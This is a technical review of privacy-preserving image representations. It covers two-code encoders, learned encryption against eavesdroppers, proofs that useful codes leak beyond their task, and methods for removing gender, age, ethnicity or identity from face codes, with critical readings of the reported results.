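Hadad and colleagues ran a small test on images of a grey rectangle in one of ten positions on a black or white background, with position as the label. They used an adversary during training to remove the label from the second code, and trained the adversary on three batches for every batch given to the encoder, because the adversary needed more steps to keep up. A new classifier could then read the background perfectly from the second code, but could guess the position only slightly better than at random.

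Sun and colleagues follow the same order with a discriminator in place of the adversary:

1. For 30 passes through the training images, the private encoder and its classifier learn to predict the private attribute.
2. The private encoder is now frozen. For 50 more passes, the public encoder and the decoder learn to lower the reconstruction error, and the public encoder also learns to lower the estimated dependence between the codes. The discriminator trains in alternation with them.

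Freezing the private encoder keeps H(S|Zs) fixed during the second stage. If the private code misses some sensitive information in the first stage, nothing in the second stops the public code from encoding it. The private code may also hold more than the private attribute, just as Song and Shmatikov's gender networks also learned race. The dependence penalty then pushes that extra information out of the public code, even if it is harmless and useful to the recipient.

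Collapse can also affect the code that training is meant to clean. In 2026 *TraceDiffusion* reported difficulty training a short identity code that distinguishes people well without revealing their other attributes. Standard adversarial methods tended to erase the identity signal once the penalty was strong enough to suppress the attributes, while weaker penalties left the attributes readable.

After the second stage, the sender can transmit the public code as it is. To protect the private code, Sun and colleagues encrypt it with a small network that mixes it with a password known only to the sender and the receiver. Another network at the receiver uses the password to undo the mixing. The encryption is learned because standard ciphers work on bits and would block the gradients that train the rest of the system. In this last stage, both encoders stay frozen, and the encryption networks learn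 to keep the reconstruction error low while maximizing simulated eavesdroppers' uncertainty about the attribute.

### Coloured digits

The first experiment used handwritten digits, each drawn in one of ten colours chosen at random. Colour was the private attribute. The legitimate receiver's channel had a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, so the signal was 1,000 times as strong as the noise. The eavesdropper's channel ranged from −15 decibels, where the noise was about 32 times as strong as the signal, to 15 decibels, where the ratio was reversed.

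The table gives the eavesdropper's accuracy on the clearest of these channels. The last column gives the minimum leakage needed for that accuracy, by Fano's inequality.

| System | Accuracy on colour | Leakage of at least |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy training, part of the code discarded at random | 57.0% | 0.97 bits |
| Adversarial training | 36.5% | 0.36 bits |
| Full system, private code encrypted | 19.5% | 0.06 bits |
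| Public code only | 14.1% | 0.01 bits |
| Blind guess | 10.0% | 0 |

Sun and colleagues kept the systems' reconstruction errors close, so that none would score better on privacy merely because it sent a worse picture. The exception was the system that sends only the public code, which had a mean squared error about 0.01 higher. Its reconstructed digits all had similar colours, but their shapes were still legible.

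Most of the published accuracies for digits are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they come from a batch of 128 images rather than the full test set of 10,000. If so, the full system's advantage over adversarial training is about 22 images, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between the full system and the public code alone is only seven images and could be chance.

On the noisiest channel, every system kept the eavesdropper near 10%, including the one with no privacy training. Noise explains this, since at −15 decibels each transmitted number can carry at most about 0.02 bits, compared with 2.5 bits at 15 decibels. Only the results on clear channels are much help in judging whether the codes are separate.

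*Privacy-Aware Joint Source-Channel Coding for image transmission based on Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2023) studied the version that sends only the public code. After the two stages of training, the method sets the private code to zero and trains the decoder a little longer without it. The eavesdropper's accuracy on colour stayed close to guessing as its channel improved, but rose clearly with adversarial training. Training uses only the legitimate receiver's channel, so the method needs no assumption about the quality of the eavesdropper's channel.

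Colour is unusually easy to remove because it was assigned at random. A digit's shape gives no information about its colour, so a public code can describe the shape in full without revealing the colour. Ethnicity is harder to remove because it correlates with many features that a decoder needs to draw a recognisable face.

### Faces and the largest ethnic group

The second experiment used UTKFace, a collection of 23,705 photographs. The private attribute was ethnicity, labeled as White, Black, Asian, Indian or other. Gokhale, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, counted 10,078 images in the largest category, so an attacker who always guesses that category is right 42.5% of the time.

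| System | Accuracy on ethnicity at 15 decibels |
|---|---|
| No privacy training, part of the code discarded at random | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training | 48.4% |
| Public code only | 43.8% |
| Always naming the largest group | 42.5% |
| Full system, private code encrypted | 40.6% |

Sun and colleagues concluded that their full system protects ethnicity better than the alternatives, but an eavesdropper who scores 40.6% would have scored higher by guessing without the transmission.

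The accuracies for faces in this comparison also seem to come from a batch of only 64 photographs out of a test set of 4,705, because every one is a multiple of 1/64, to within rounding. Adversarial training and the full system would then differ by five faces, and the full system and the public code alone by two. With 64 photographs, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about six percentage points. Only the system with no privacy training is clearly above the blind guess.

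The attacker was also a weak classifier, with two fully connected layers and 16 hidden units, trained for five passes through the data. At −15 decibels it identified ethnicity correctly 22% of the time with the full system and at most 30% with any other system, far below the 42.5% it could have reached by always giving the same answer.

Sun and colleagues also tested a conventional transmitter that encrypts the whole compressed image with AES, a standard cipher. Without the key, its output should reveal nothing about ethnicity. A classifier trained on this output was right about 35% of the time on every channel. An attacker with no information about ethnicity can therefore score between 35% and 42.5%, so the full system's 40.6% does not establish whether the public code contains such information.

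The bound from the five-class example suggests that even a small leakage would matter here. With UTKFace's unequal groups, the entropy of ethnicity is 2.09 bits, and a leakage of 0.4 bits would allow an attacker to reach 63% accuracy, slightly more than this attacker got from the system with no privacy training.

### When the eavesdropper's channel is better than expected

The learned encryption depends on the channel that Sun and colleagues assume for the eavesdropper during training. If the assumed channel is very noisy, the noise already hides most of the private code, so training puts little pressure on the encryption network to hide it further. A real eavesdropper with a clearer channel can then recover more of the private code than the designer expected.

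| Assumed channel in training | Accuracy on colour at 15 decibels | Accuracy on ethnicity at 15 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| −15 decibels | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| 5 decibels | 46.9% | 48.4% |
| 15 decibels | 19.5% | 40.6% |

In the worst case on digits, the eavesdropper inferred the colour as often as it did from a system with no privacy training. The leak must come from the encrypted private code, because the public code's encoder was already frozen when the encryption training began, and the public code on its own gave an accuracy of 14.1%. Sun and colleagues recommend training for a strong eavesdropper, although this reduces picture quality somewhat.

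They also tested an eavesdropper who has the decryption network and guesses a wrong password. This attacker did about as well as one with only the public code. That is encouraging, but the learned encryption lacks the kind of security proof cryptographers expect, and an attacker could analyze it in ways the experiment did not test.

### Replacing the private code with an invented one

An owner who wants to publish a photograph can also replace its private code. In *Decouple-and-Sample*, Singh, Garza and colleagues (2022) imagined a hospital that wants to share face images while hiding each patient's ethnicity, without knowing in advance how recipients will use them. Their encoder turns an image into 32 numbers, of which the first 8 form the private code. The method then draws an artificial private code from a model of the codes in each ethnic group, joins it to the real public code and decodes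 the two into a new face. The artificial code does not depend on the patient's own private code, so any clue to the patient's true ethnicity must come from the public code.

All parts of this system train together, with no separate stage for the private code. A private code of 8 numbers has much less room for the whole image than one of 32, so collapse should be less likely. Singh and colleagues noted that releasing only zeros would trivially achieve independence, so they included a reconstruction term.

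Singh and colleagues used a stronger attacker than Sun and colleagues did. They took a large image classifier already trained on other pictures and trained it further on the altered faces. On UTKFace, it identified the original ethnicity 47.4% of the time when they replaced the private code and 49.8% when they set the code to zero. The best guess without the image would be right 44% of the time on their split of the data, so both results suggest that the public code still leaked some ethnicity. The altered images remained useful, since a gender classifier trained on them was 86% accurate on ordinary photographs. When the images were instead protected by adversarially trained noise, the gender classifier was 80% accurate and ethnicity was identified 69.5% of the time.

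Singh and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective one at a time, which gives some evidence of what the penalty between the two codes contributes. They measured dependence between the codes with distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are independent and needs no extra network. Their objective also includes a classifier trained to predict the private attribute from the private code, so that the code retains it, and an adversary trained to predict the same attribute from the public code.

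| Parts included | Attacker's accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Private classifier | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| Private classifier and dependence penalty | 67.5% | 53.9% |
| Private classifier and adversary | 63.2% | 53.4% |
| All three | 61.3% | 57.0% |

Adding the dependence penalty to the private classifier lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than one point, while adding the adversary lowered it by five. The penalty helped more when the adversary was already present, and using both gave the best results on both measures. Unlike the adversary, which targets the private attribute specifically, the penalty applies equally to all information the codes share, so the little that remains can still be about that attribute.

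This comparison suggests that Sun and colleagues' system might benefit from an adversary on the public code. The β term and the dependence penalty are sufficient in theory, but only if training brings both I(Zt;Zs) and H(S|Zs) very close to zero. The comparison does not show how well their discriminator works, because distance correlation is a different measure and the differences are small.

### Learned noise instead of a password

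A shared password is inconvenient if the sender and receiver have never been in contact. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels with Learnable Differential Privacy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to avoid one, which also splits a face into private and public codes. A pretrained face generator already describes a face with separate codes for parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and the designer chooses which of these to protect instead of training the split with mutual information. This is simple and leaves the public codes unchanged, but choosing by facial part does not ensure that an attribute such as ethnicity is protected, because it shows in many parts at once.

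The sender adds noise to the private codes, and the receiver removes it with a trained network. Training against a discriminator makes the noise resemble the kind that differential privacy prescribes, but the noise also has a hidden pattern that lets the receiver's network recognise and subtract it. The designer can adjust the amount of noise to suit the protection wanted. To measure privacy, Chen and colleagues had a face-recognition system compare the original with the eavesdropper's reconstruction, and counted a success when the system classified the two as different people. At similar levels of security, the legitimate receiver recovered better likenesses than with an earlier method that used conventional noise.

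Real differential privacy still holds after any later processing, so no network could undo its noise without some additional secret. If the receiver's network can restore the private codes, an eavesdropper with a copy of that network and a similar channel can too. Chen and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper may know the network's design but not its trained weights or which codes are private. The weights and the list of private codes must therefore stay secret, like Sun and colleagues' password.

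## The 2024 proof that useful representations leak beyond their task

Sun and colleagues' system protects one attribute, which the designer must name before training. A more ambitious aim is a code that serves its task and reveals nothing else. Osia and colleagues suggested something close to this in 2018, and other researchers repeated the idea for several years without defining it. Stadler and colleagues defined it and proved that, for many ordinary tasks, no encoder can achieve it.

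The idea comes from the principle of least privilege in computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 recommendation that every program and user have only the access their job requires. For images, this would mean giving a company that detects smiles a code that reveals only whether the person is smiling. Some researchers also hoped that this approach would reduce accuracy less than differential privacy does.

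### Defining "nothing else"

Stadler and colleagues measure utility in two ways. The first is the mutual information I(T;Z) between the task label T and the code Z. The second is the gain in accuracy, in bits, when guessing T. They also use this gain to measure leakage, with S in place of T.

Anyone who reveals a task label also reveals whatever correlates with it. In the face dataset that Stadler and colleagues used, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a service that rates attractiveness learns something about gender even if it receives only the rating. They call this the task's fundamental leakage, and their definition counts only what the code adds to it. A code satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

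Pr[correct guess of S from Z and T] / Pr[correct guess of S from T] ≤ 2^γ

When γ = 0, the code reveals nothing beyond what the label reveals. "Every attribute" includes any S, which can depend on the image, the label and chance, even if a person would not recognise it as a trait.

An earlier version of the definition left out T and excluded only the case where S is the label itself. That was too strict, because an attribute that matches "smiling" in all but a handful of photographs still counted as different, and any useful smile detector reveals it.

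### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible images and labels, and that every image could carry every label with some probability above zero. The second assumption suits subjective labels such as "smiling", on which annotators disagree. Under these assumptions, any code that satisfies least privilege with parameter γ has

utility ≤ γ

on either measure of utility. A code with 0.5 bits of utility therefore leaks at least 0.5 bits about some attribute, beyond what the label gives away.

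The proof starts from maximal leakage, the largest gain that a code offers an attacker on any attribute. It has a simple formula:

L = log₂ Σ max p(z|x)

For each code value z, one finds the highest probability with which any image x produces it, then adds up these probabilities. Every image could have every label, so the search still covers all images when the attacker already knows the label, and L stays the same. The parameter γ must therefore be at least L. The label is related to the code only through the image, so by a version of the data-processing inequality, the code's utility cannot exceed L.

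For example, suppose half of all photographs show a grin and half a straight face. Annotators label 90% of the grins and 10% of the straight faces "smiling". An encoder releases one bit, grin or no grin. The recipient can then predict the label with 90% accuracy instead of 50%, so the utility is 0.85 bits when measured by the accuracy gain and 0.53 bits when measured by mutual information. The maximal leakage is log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit.

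An attribute that leaks this full bit is odd. Among the photographs labelled "smiling", the straight faces form one class and the grins are divided at random into nine more, so that each class holds 10% of the photographs. Among those labelled "not smiling", the grins form one class and the straight faces are divided at random into nine. Someone who knows only the label guesses the class correctly 10% of the time. Someone who also has the code always gets the class right for the rarer type of face and has a one-in-nine chance for the common type, for an overall accuracy of 20%.

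If the annotators disagreed with the face only 0.1% of the time, the same construction would need 1,000 classes. The gain would still be 1 bit, but the attacker's accuracy would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The mutual information between code and image, given the label, would be 0.011 bits. If the annotators never disagreed with the face, the label would already determine the code and nothing further would leak. Stadler and colleagues prove this exception in general, showing that an encoder can achieve γ = 0 by releasing the label itself when the image determines the label.

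The theorem also needs the definition to include attributes that depend on the label. In the example with 90% agreement, an attacker gains at most 0.15 bits from the code on any attribute of the image alone. An attacker without the code can assume that "smiling" means a grin, which is right 90% of the time, and so do at least 90% as well as one who has it. Since 0.15 bits is less than the code's utility on either measure, the theorem would be false here if it covered only attributes of the image.

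Stadler and colleagues also proved that local differential privacy implies least privilege with the same parameter. The two share an upper limit on utility, but differential privacy may fall much further below it, so the proof does not support their conclusion that least privilege cannot offer an alternative with less loss of utility. For example, the grin detector satisfies least privilege at 1 bit and has 0.85 bits of utility. An encoder that satisfies local differential privacy at the same level, a factor of two, can report the true bit only two thirds of the time, which gives the recipient 63% accuracy and 0.34 bits of utility.

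### What the trained networks leaked

The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, so experiments are needed to show whether recognisable ones do. Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs, and chose 12 attributes whose labels are subjective. They trained a small convolutional network on one attribute at a time and took the code from its last layer. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict each of the other attributes from the code and the task label. For this they used 2,629 photographs that had not been used to train the network.

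For every task, at least one other attribute had a gain larger than the code's utility. A network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker identify people labelled "white". One trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained to detect heavy makeup revealed pale skin and attractiveness.

They then retrained each network to hide whichever attribute had leaked most, by training the encoder against an adversary with gradient reversal. Leakage of that attribute fell, but leakage of another still exceeded the code's utility. Stadler and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole. The pattern was similar with a larger network, codes from earlier layers, and the gradients that users send in collaborative training. It also appeared in 5.2 million hospital records. On census data, where the task was to predict income and training used a maximum-entropy adversary, the gain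 exceeded the utility for two of the four attributes tested.

These comparisons depend partly on how common each attribute is. If 90% of people share a value, always guessing that value is already 90% accurate, so the gain cannot exceed 0.15 bits. A task with such a label will have low utility however good the network is, and many attributes can leak more than that. The leaks are real, but for some tasks a leak can exceed the utility and still be small.

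Later work also found leakage of recognisable attributes. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models for a one-word answer to whether an object was in a picture. They then examined the models' scores for possible first words. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed whether someone had blurred the picture or added noise. With more scores, simple classifiers could also read the object's size and material when the question had not mentioned them, and to some extent the properties of other objects. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) attributes such leaks to the purpose of embeddings, since one built for image search has to place similar pictures close together.

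*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "least privilege" to language models by limiting which internal computations a model can use for each request. This is a different definition and does not affect the theorem.

### Hiding one attribute named in advance

Designers of two-code encoders usually make a narrower claim, that the public code will not reveal one particular attribute. The theorem does not rule this out. For example, the code described earlier, which numbers each of 500 people within their ethnic group, has a maximal leakage of 6.97 bits but reveals nothing about ethnicity. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can sometimes limit the leakage of a single attribute.

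*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument that a code can hide a private attribute S and lose little other information. It shows that a code with no leakage about S can hold at most H(X|S) bits about the image X. If the image determines S, this limit is H(X) − H(S), so hiding gender could remove as little as 1 bit of the information in a photograph. A code reaches the limit when someone who has both the code and S can rebuild the image exactly, as Pan and colleagues trained their decoder to do.

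However, not every population allows a code to reach that limit. In controlled tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, existing methods either left a lot of information about the attribute or destroyed everything useful. The remaining bits may also be useless for the task, especially if S is correlated with it. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2019) proved a lower bound on this trade-off for a single fixed attribute. In its experiments, adversarial training often gave the best compromise.

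The theorem still matters for two-code systems, because the recipient decides what to infer from the public code. Sun and colleagues' public code should contain nearly everything needed to redraw a face except ethnicity. Maximal leakage is never smaller than I(X;Z), so the more information a code holds about the picture, the more it must leak about some attribute, whether or not the labels are uncertain. The whack-a-mole results suggest that this attribute may well be one people care about. Someone who wants to hide their ethnicity may be just as concerned about revealing their age or health.

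A guarantee for a named attribute also depends on the population. If an attacker knows that only two of the 500 people use a service, number 1 from one group and number 2 from another, the number reveals the group. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) proposed a privacy measure for data releases, meant to protect one known secret in every possible population. By that standard, zero leakage would require any two photographs with different values of S to produce the same distribution of codes. If S has at least two values, every photograph must then produce the same distribution, which makes the code useless.

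### Identity determines recorded attributes

A photograph normally shows one definite person, so the theorem's assumption about uncertain labels fits face recognition poorly. Öztürk and colleagues give a simpler argument for this case. If a code determines who someone is, and the records give each person one gender, then the code also determines the recorded gender, and the remaining uncertainty H(S|Z) is zero. For the code to be independent of gender, H(S|Z) would have to equal H(S), which is above zero whenever the records include more than one gender. A code that identifies everyone therefore cannot be independent of gender, and removing gender completely must reduce recognition accuracy. The argument does not apply to smiling, which varies between photographs of the same person.

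One can also calculate how much identity information has to go. With identity as the task T,

I(S;Z) ≥ I(T;Z) − H(T|S)

because a code's information about identity consists of its information about the group and its information about which member of the group the person is. In the example of 500 people, H(T|S) is 6.97 bits. A code that keeps 8.5 of the 8.97 bits of identity must leak at least 1.53 of the 2 bits about ethnicity.

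Removing all information about a person's group from the code severely limits how accurately the person can be identified. Naming the right person also identifies their group, and if the code reveals nothing about the group, the best guess is always the largest one. The chance of naming the right person is therefore at most the largest group's share, which is 25% with four equal groups and 50% with two equal genders, however many people there are.

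Verification, which only checks whether two codes belong to the same person, could lose much less. For example, given a million people, half of them men, an encoder could pair each man with a different woman and give both the same code. The codes would then reveal nothing about gender, and the system would accept every genuine pair and only about one in a million pairs of different people. No real encoder could do this for strangers, and measured losses are far larger, but the argument alone does not imply a large loss in verification.

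An attacker who has a person's template labelled with their gender can match a new template to it and learn the gender that way. Öztürk and colleagues therefore measure leakage only on people whose templates the attacker has not seen, and point out that removing gender information protects only those people.

### Attributes that correlate with the task

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the discussion to a single named attribute. They proved that if the task and the attribute are correlated, a useful code that is independent of the attribute must still reveal it to someone who knows the task label. The balanced code for two correlated bits had this weakness, and they showed that no other code avoids it when T and S each have two values.

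For the proof, suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men are smiling, and that the code reveals nothing more about gender once you know whether the person is smiling. Take any quantity computed from the code, and let its average be a for smiling people and b for the rest. Its average is then 0.6a + 0.4b for women and 0.4a + 0.6b for men. If the code is independent of gender, these two averages must be equal, so a = b. Since this holds for every quantity, the code carries no information about smiling either.

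A designer must therefore choose between a code that hides the attribute from someone who has only the code and one that reveals nothing about the attribute beyond what the task label reveals. He and colleagues argue for the second when the recipient is entitled to learn the label. They compared the two on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, as the private attribute. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

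LEACE, an existing method, adjusts the codes so that their average is the same with and without a tube. No linear classifier can then detect the tube in the data used to fit the method. TC-LEACE, a variant by He and colleagues, equalises the averages separately among patients with the same diagnosis. Each score in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

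| | Unprotected | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, from the code alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack on LEACE's codes still predicted the tube with a score of 0.771. A comparison with the label alone, like Eid and colleagues' "label-only floor", would miss this leakage, because the attack scored 0.804 overall and the diagnosis alone scores 0.886.

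TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. Neither method hid the tube well. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the evidence for that group is limited.

He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes on celebrity faces with four general-purpose encoders. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the private attribute. The proof explains little of this leakage, because most of these pairs were weakly correlated and a linear attacker scored just 0.58 on one encoder's codes. Most of the leak was nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove.

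Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove a specified attribute from representations of text. They trained a series of encoders to reduce nonlinear dependence on the attribute while keeping information about the task. Task accuracy fell less for representations from more capable language models, which already separated the attribute from the task more cleanly.

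## Separating identity from other attributes in face images, 2020 to 2026

Identity can be either the information a system needs from a face image or the information it should hide. A passport gate needs a person's identity but not their gender, while a shop that counts smiling customers needs expressions but not identities. Both could use an encoder that separates identity from other attributes, but the gate would release the identity code and the shop would release the other one. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) similarly distinguishes privacy-preserving face recognition, which should hide age, gender and race, from software that disguises the person in a photograph, which is designed to keep such traits.

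As Öztürk and colleagues pointed out in *TEMPER*, a person's identity determines their recorded gender, so the separation cannot be complete in either case. Any information that identity and an attribute share must end up in one code, the other or both.

### Matching the statistics of men and women

*Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues, 2020) presented PFRNet, a network that removes gender from face templates. One encoder turns an existing template of 512 numbers into a public code of 496 numbers for recognising the person, and another turns it into a private code of 16 numbers for gender. A decoder rebuilds the template from both codes.

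PFRNet has no adversary and no estimate of mutual information. For each batch of templates, the program averages every number in the public code over the men and over the women, then does the same with the squares of the numbers. Training shrinks the differences between the two sets of averages. For the private code, it lowers

e^(−d²)

where d is the difference between the men's and women's averages. This loss falls as the two groups move apart.

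To test the result, Bortolato and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict gender from the codes. They measured recognition with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine pairs as often as it accepts impostor pairs. The test sets had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing gender at random is wrong 50% of the time.

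| Dataset | Gender errors | Verification errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.8% → 43.5% | 5.9% → 8.6% |
| LFW | 4.9% → 41.4% | 1.8% → 2.8% |
| Adience | 14.5% → 50.2% | 5.6% → 6.4% |

An earlier method, which deletes the template's most gender-specific numbers, had the same verification error on CelebA but raised gender errors only to 21.4%.

Equal averages do not guarantee that a code hides gender. Suppose a code has two numbers, each either 1 or −1. The two numbers always match for men and always differ for women, with both possibilities equally common in each group. Each number then averages zero in both groups, and the averages of its square and all higher powers also match. Yet the product of the two numbers gives the person's gender every time, so the code leaks the full 1 bit. A logistic regression would do no better than guessing, because it takes a weighted sum of the numbers and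 never multiplies them. PFRNet's test therefore cannot detect this kind of leak, which its training does not prevent.

The recognition results also give reason for doubt. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) observed that very similar face codes usually come from faces with similar attributes. A code that still works for recognition has to keep similar faces close together, so an attacker may be able to infer gender by comparing codes, without training a gender classifier.

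The private code contained information about identity as well as gender. When used for face verification on CelebA, it had an equal error rate of 23.8%, well below the 50% expected from a code unrelated to identity. An owner who stores the code's 16 numbers is therefore storing a rough face template.

The size of PFRNet's codes made little difference. Bortolato and colleagues tried nine combinations of sizes, totaling 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers, and even a single private number was enough to suppress gender in the public code, which is plausible because the attribute holds at most 1 bit. Separate encoders mattered much more. When one encoder produced all 512 numbers, with the last 16 assigned to gender, the classifier misread gender from CelebA's public codes only 2.1% of the time, hardly more than from the original templates.

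### Removing age to recognise people better

In 2021 Hou, Li and Wang, in *Disentangled Representation for Age-Invariant Face Recognition*, used mutual information to separate identity from age, so that people can be recognised years later, such as a missing child who has grown up. Their network computes 512 numbers from a face, derives an age code from them with a single linear layer, and subtracts the age code to get the identity code. One classifier learns to recognise people from the identity code, and another learns to assign the age code to one of eight to ten age groups. Training also minimises the mutual information between the two codes as estimated by CLUB, which was designed as an upper bound on it. The program updates CLUB's learned model five times for every update of the encoder, so that the model keeps up with the changing codes.

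| Test | Recognition only | With age classifier | With CLUB as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | 99.00% | 99.10% | 99.43% |
| FG-NET | 93.20% | 93.40% | 94.21% |
| AgeDB, 30-year gaps | 95.11% | 95.40% | 96.10% |

The age classifier alone helped very little, so most of the gain seems to come from the penalty between the codes. On LFW, which does not focus on age gaps, accuracy was 99.25%, slightly below several older methods.

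Hou and colleagues aimed to improve recognition, not privacy, and did not test whether a new classifier could predict age from the identity code. It probably could, because both codes are linear transforms of the same 512 numbers, and anyone who knows the layer's weights can undo the subtraction unless the layer has learned to cancel some directions completely. CLUB's estimate can still fall during training because its learned model predicts the age code only roughly.

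### Two codes and four classifiers

In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) treat identity as the private information. They train a public code to reveal attributes such as a smile and a private code to capture identity, then discard the private code after training. The "private representations" in the title are the public codes, which are meant to preserve privacy.

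Each code has 512 numbers. The encoder's early layers serve both, and it splits into two streams only near the end. Four classifiers then shape the codes:

- A predictor reads the task attributes from the public code.
- A predictor reads identity from the private code.
- An adversary tries to read identity from the public code.
- An adversary tries to read the task attributes from the private code.

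The encoder learns to help the predictors and keep the adversaries' predictions uncertain. Training first prepares the encoder to produce useful codes, then adds the adversaries.

For the attributes, "unsure" has its usual meaning of equal probability for every value. For identity, Klein and Nabi introduced focal entropy because they considered ordinary entropy, which treats all wrong identities alike, too easy to satisfy. An identity-free code should make the 16 people who look most like a given person the hardest to tell apart, but they are only 0.16% of the 10,177 people in CelebA, so confusion among them has almost no influence on ordinary entropy.

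For each image, focal entropy divides the identities into two groups. The first contains the k most similar identities, chosen with a scoring function or from the labels, and the second contains the rest. The encoder is trained to make the adversary's probabilities equal within each group. With k = 16, the adversary's uncertainty among the 16 lookalikes counts as much as its uncertainty among the other 10,161 people.

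### How much identity focal entropy allows

Unlike ordinary entropy, focal entropy can be highest when the adversary still has some information about identity, because it allows more probability for the similar identities than for the others. It is unclear how much more, because Klein and Nabi write that each group should receive half of the probability, but their printed formula gives the similar group nearly all of it. The table shows both versions for 100 classes and k = 5. The last column is the leakage if the adversary's probabilities are accurate.

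| Goal for the adversary | Each of 5 similar classes | Each of 95 others | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Focal, half to each group | 10% | 0.53% | 1.20 bits |
| Focal, printed formula | 19% | 0.05% | 3.82 bits |

In practice they used a faster version that evens out the probabilities within each group separately. As written, it does not restrict how the probability is divided between the groups. On CelebA, a public code could satisfy it perfectly and still narrow a face down to 16 of 10,177 people, which reveals 9.3 bits about identity.

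Entropy replaces mutual information here. Since H(S) is fixed, raising the remaining uncertainty H(S|Zt) lowers the leakage by the same amount. *Beyond Inference Intervention* (2025) makes the same substitution in its analysis of a face anonymiser. The substitution is exact for ordinary entropy and a perfect adversary, but weaker for focal entropy, whose goal can be met while several bits still leak. Klein and Nabi also do not penalise the mutual information between the two codes. Their adversaries are trained to predict only identity and the labelled attributes, so anything else in the picture, such as the background, can appear in both codes.

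### The CIFAR-100 result

In the CIFAR-100 test, the encoder must reveal an object's broad class and hide its fine one. With focal entropy, the task classifier was right 82% of the time and the attacker 16%. With ordinary entropy, the figures were 70% and 16%. A kernel-based method from 2019 had already reached 80% and 16%, so the gain over earlier work was small.

Guessing among the five members of the predicted broad class would be right 16.4% of the time, so the focal-entropy attacker found nothing beyond the broad class. For ordinary entropy, the same guessing would be right 14% of the time, slightly less often than the attacker was.

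The choice of k may explain the higher task accuracy. Klein and Nabi set k to 5, and each broad class has exactly five fine classes. If the five most similar classes are the members of the same broad class, focal entropy trains the encoder to hide the differences within a broad class but not the broad class itself. Ordinary entropy penalizes the encoder for revealing the broad class, which the task is to predict. Focal entropy would then help here because its setup already specifies which information is harmless, and that advantage might not carry over to attributes without such a clear hierarchy.

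Some numbers in the comparison with older methods are doubtful. It lists the method that maximises an adversary's error at 74% on the task and 80% for the attacker. It would be strange for the attacker to score higher, because anyone who names the fine class correctly has also named the broad class. The same two numbers appear for this method on a dataset of bank customers, which suggests a copying mistake. Roy and Boddeti had also measured the attacker at about 15% on CIFAR-100.

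Klein and Nabi also credit focal entropy with good results on other datasets, but there they set k to the total number of private classes, which leaves the dissimilar group empty and makes focal entropy the same as ordinary entropy. On the faces under five kinds of lighting, for example, their attacker identified the lighting 20% of the time, the same as guessing, while identity accuracy was 90%. Roy and Boddeti also used ordinary entropy, but with a single code, and their attacker identified the lighting 40% of the time. The improvement must therefore come from the second code or from some other difference in training.

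### Hiding 10,177 celebrities

On CelebA, the task was to predict 40 attributes, such as smiling and baldness, and identity was the private information. Klein and Nabi added the parts of the objective one at a time and trained a new classifier to identify the people.

| Training | Attribute accuracy | Attacker on identity |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and attribute classifier | 91% | 75.1% |
| With adversary, ordinary entropy | 90% | 6.1% |
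| With adversary, focal entropy | 90% | 0.7% |
| The same, stronger attacker | 90% | 0.9% |
| Guessing | 80.5% | 0.01% |

The guessing figure for attributes comes from always choosing the more common value. Without the adversary, three in four people could be identified from the public code. Focal entropy prevented nearly all of these identifications and lowered attribute accuracy by one point. It did much better than ordinary entropy.

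An accuracy of 0.9% is still about ninety times that of uniform guessing, so the public code contains some information about identity. The stronger attacker was also a small network with a few layers, with about twice the capacity of the adversary used in training. Klein and Nabi acknowledge that they cannot guarantee protection against every unseen attacker. They tested only people who were in the training data and left tests on other people to future work.

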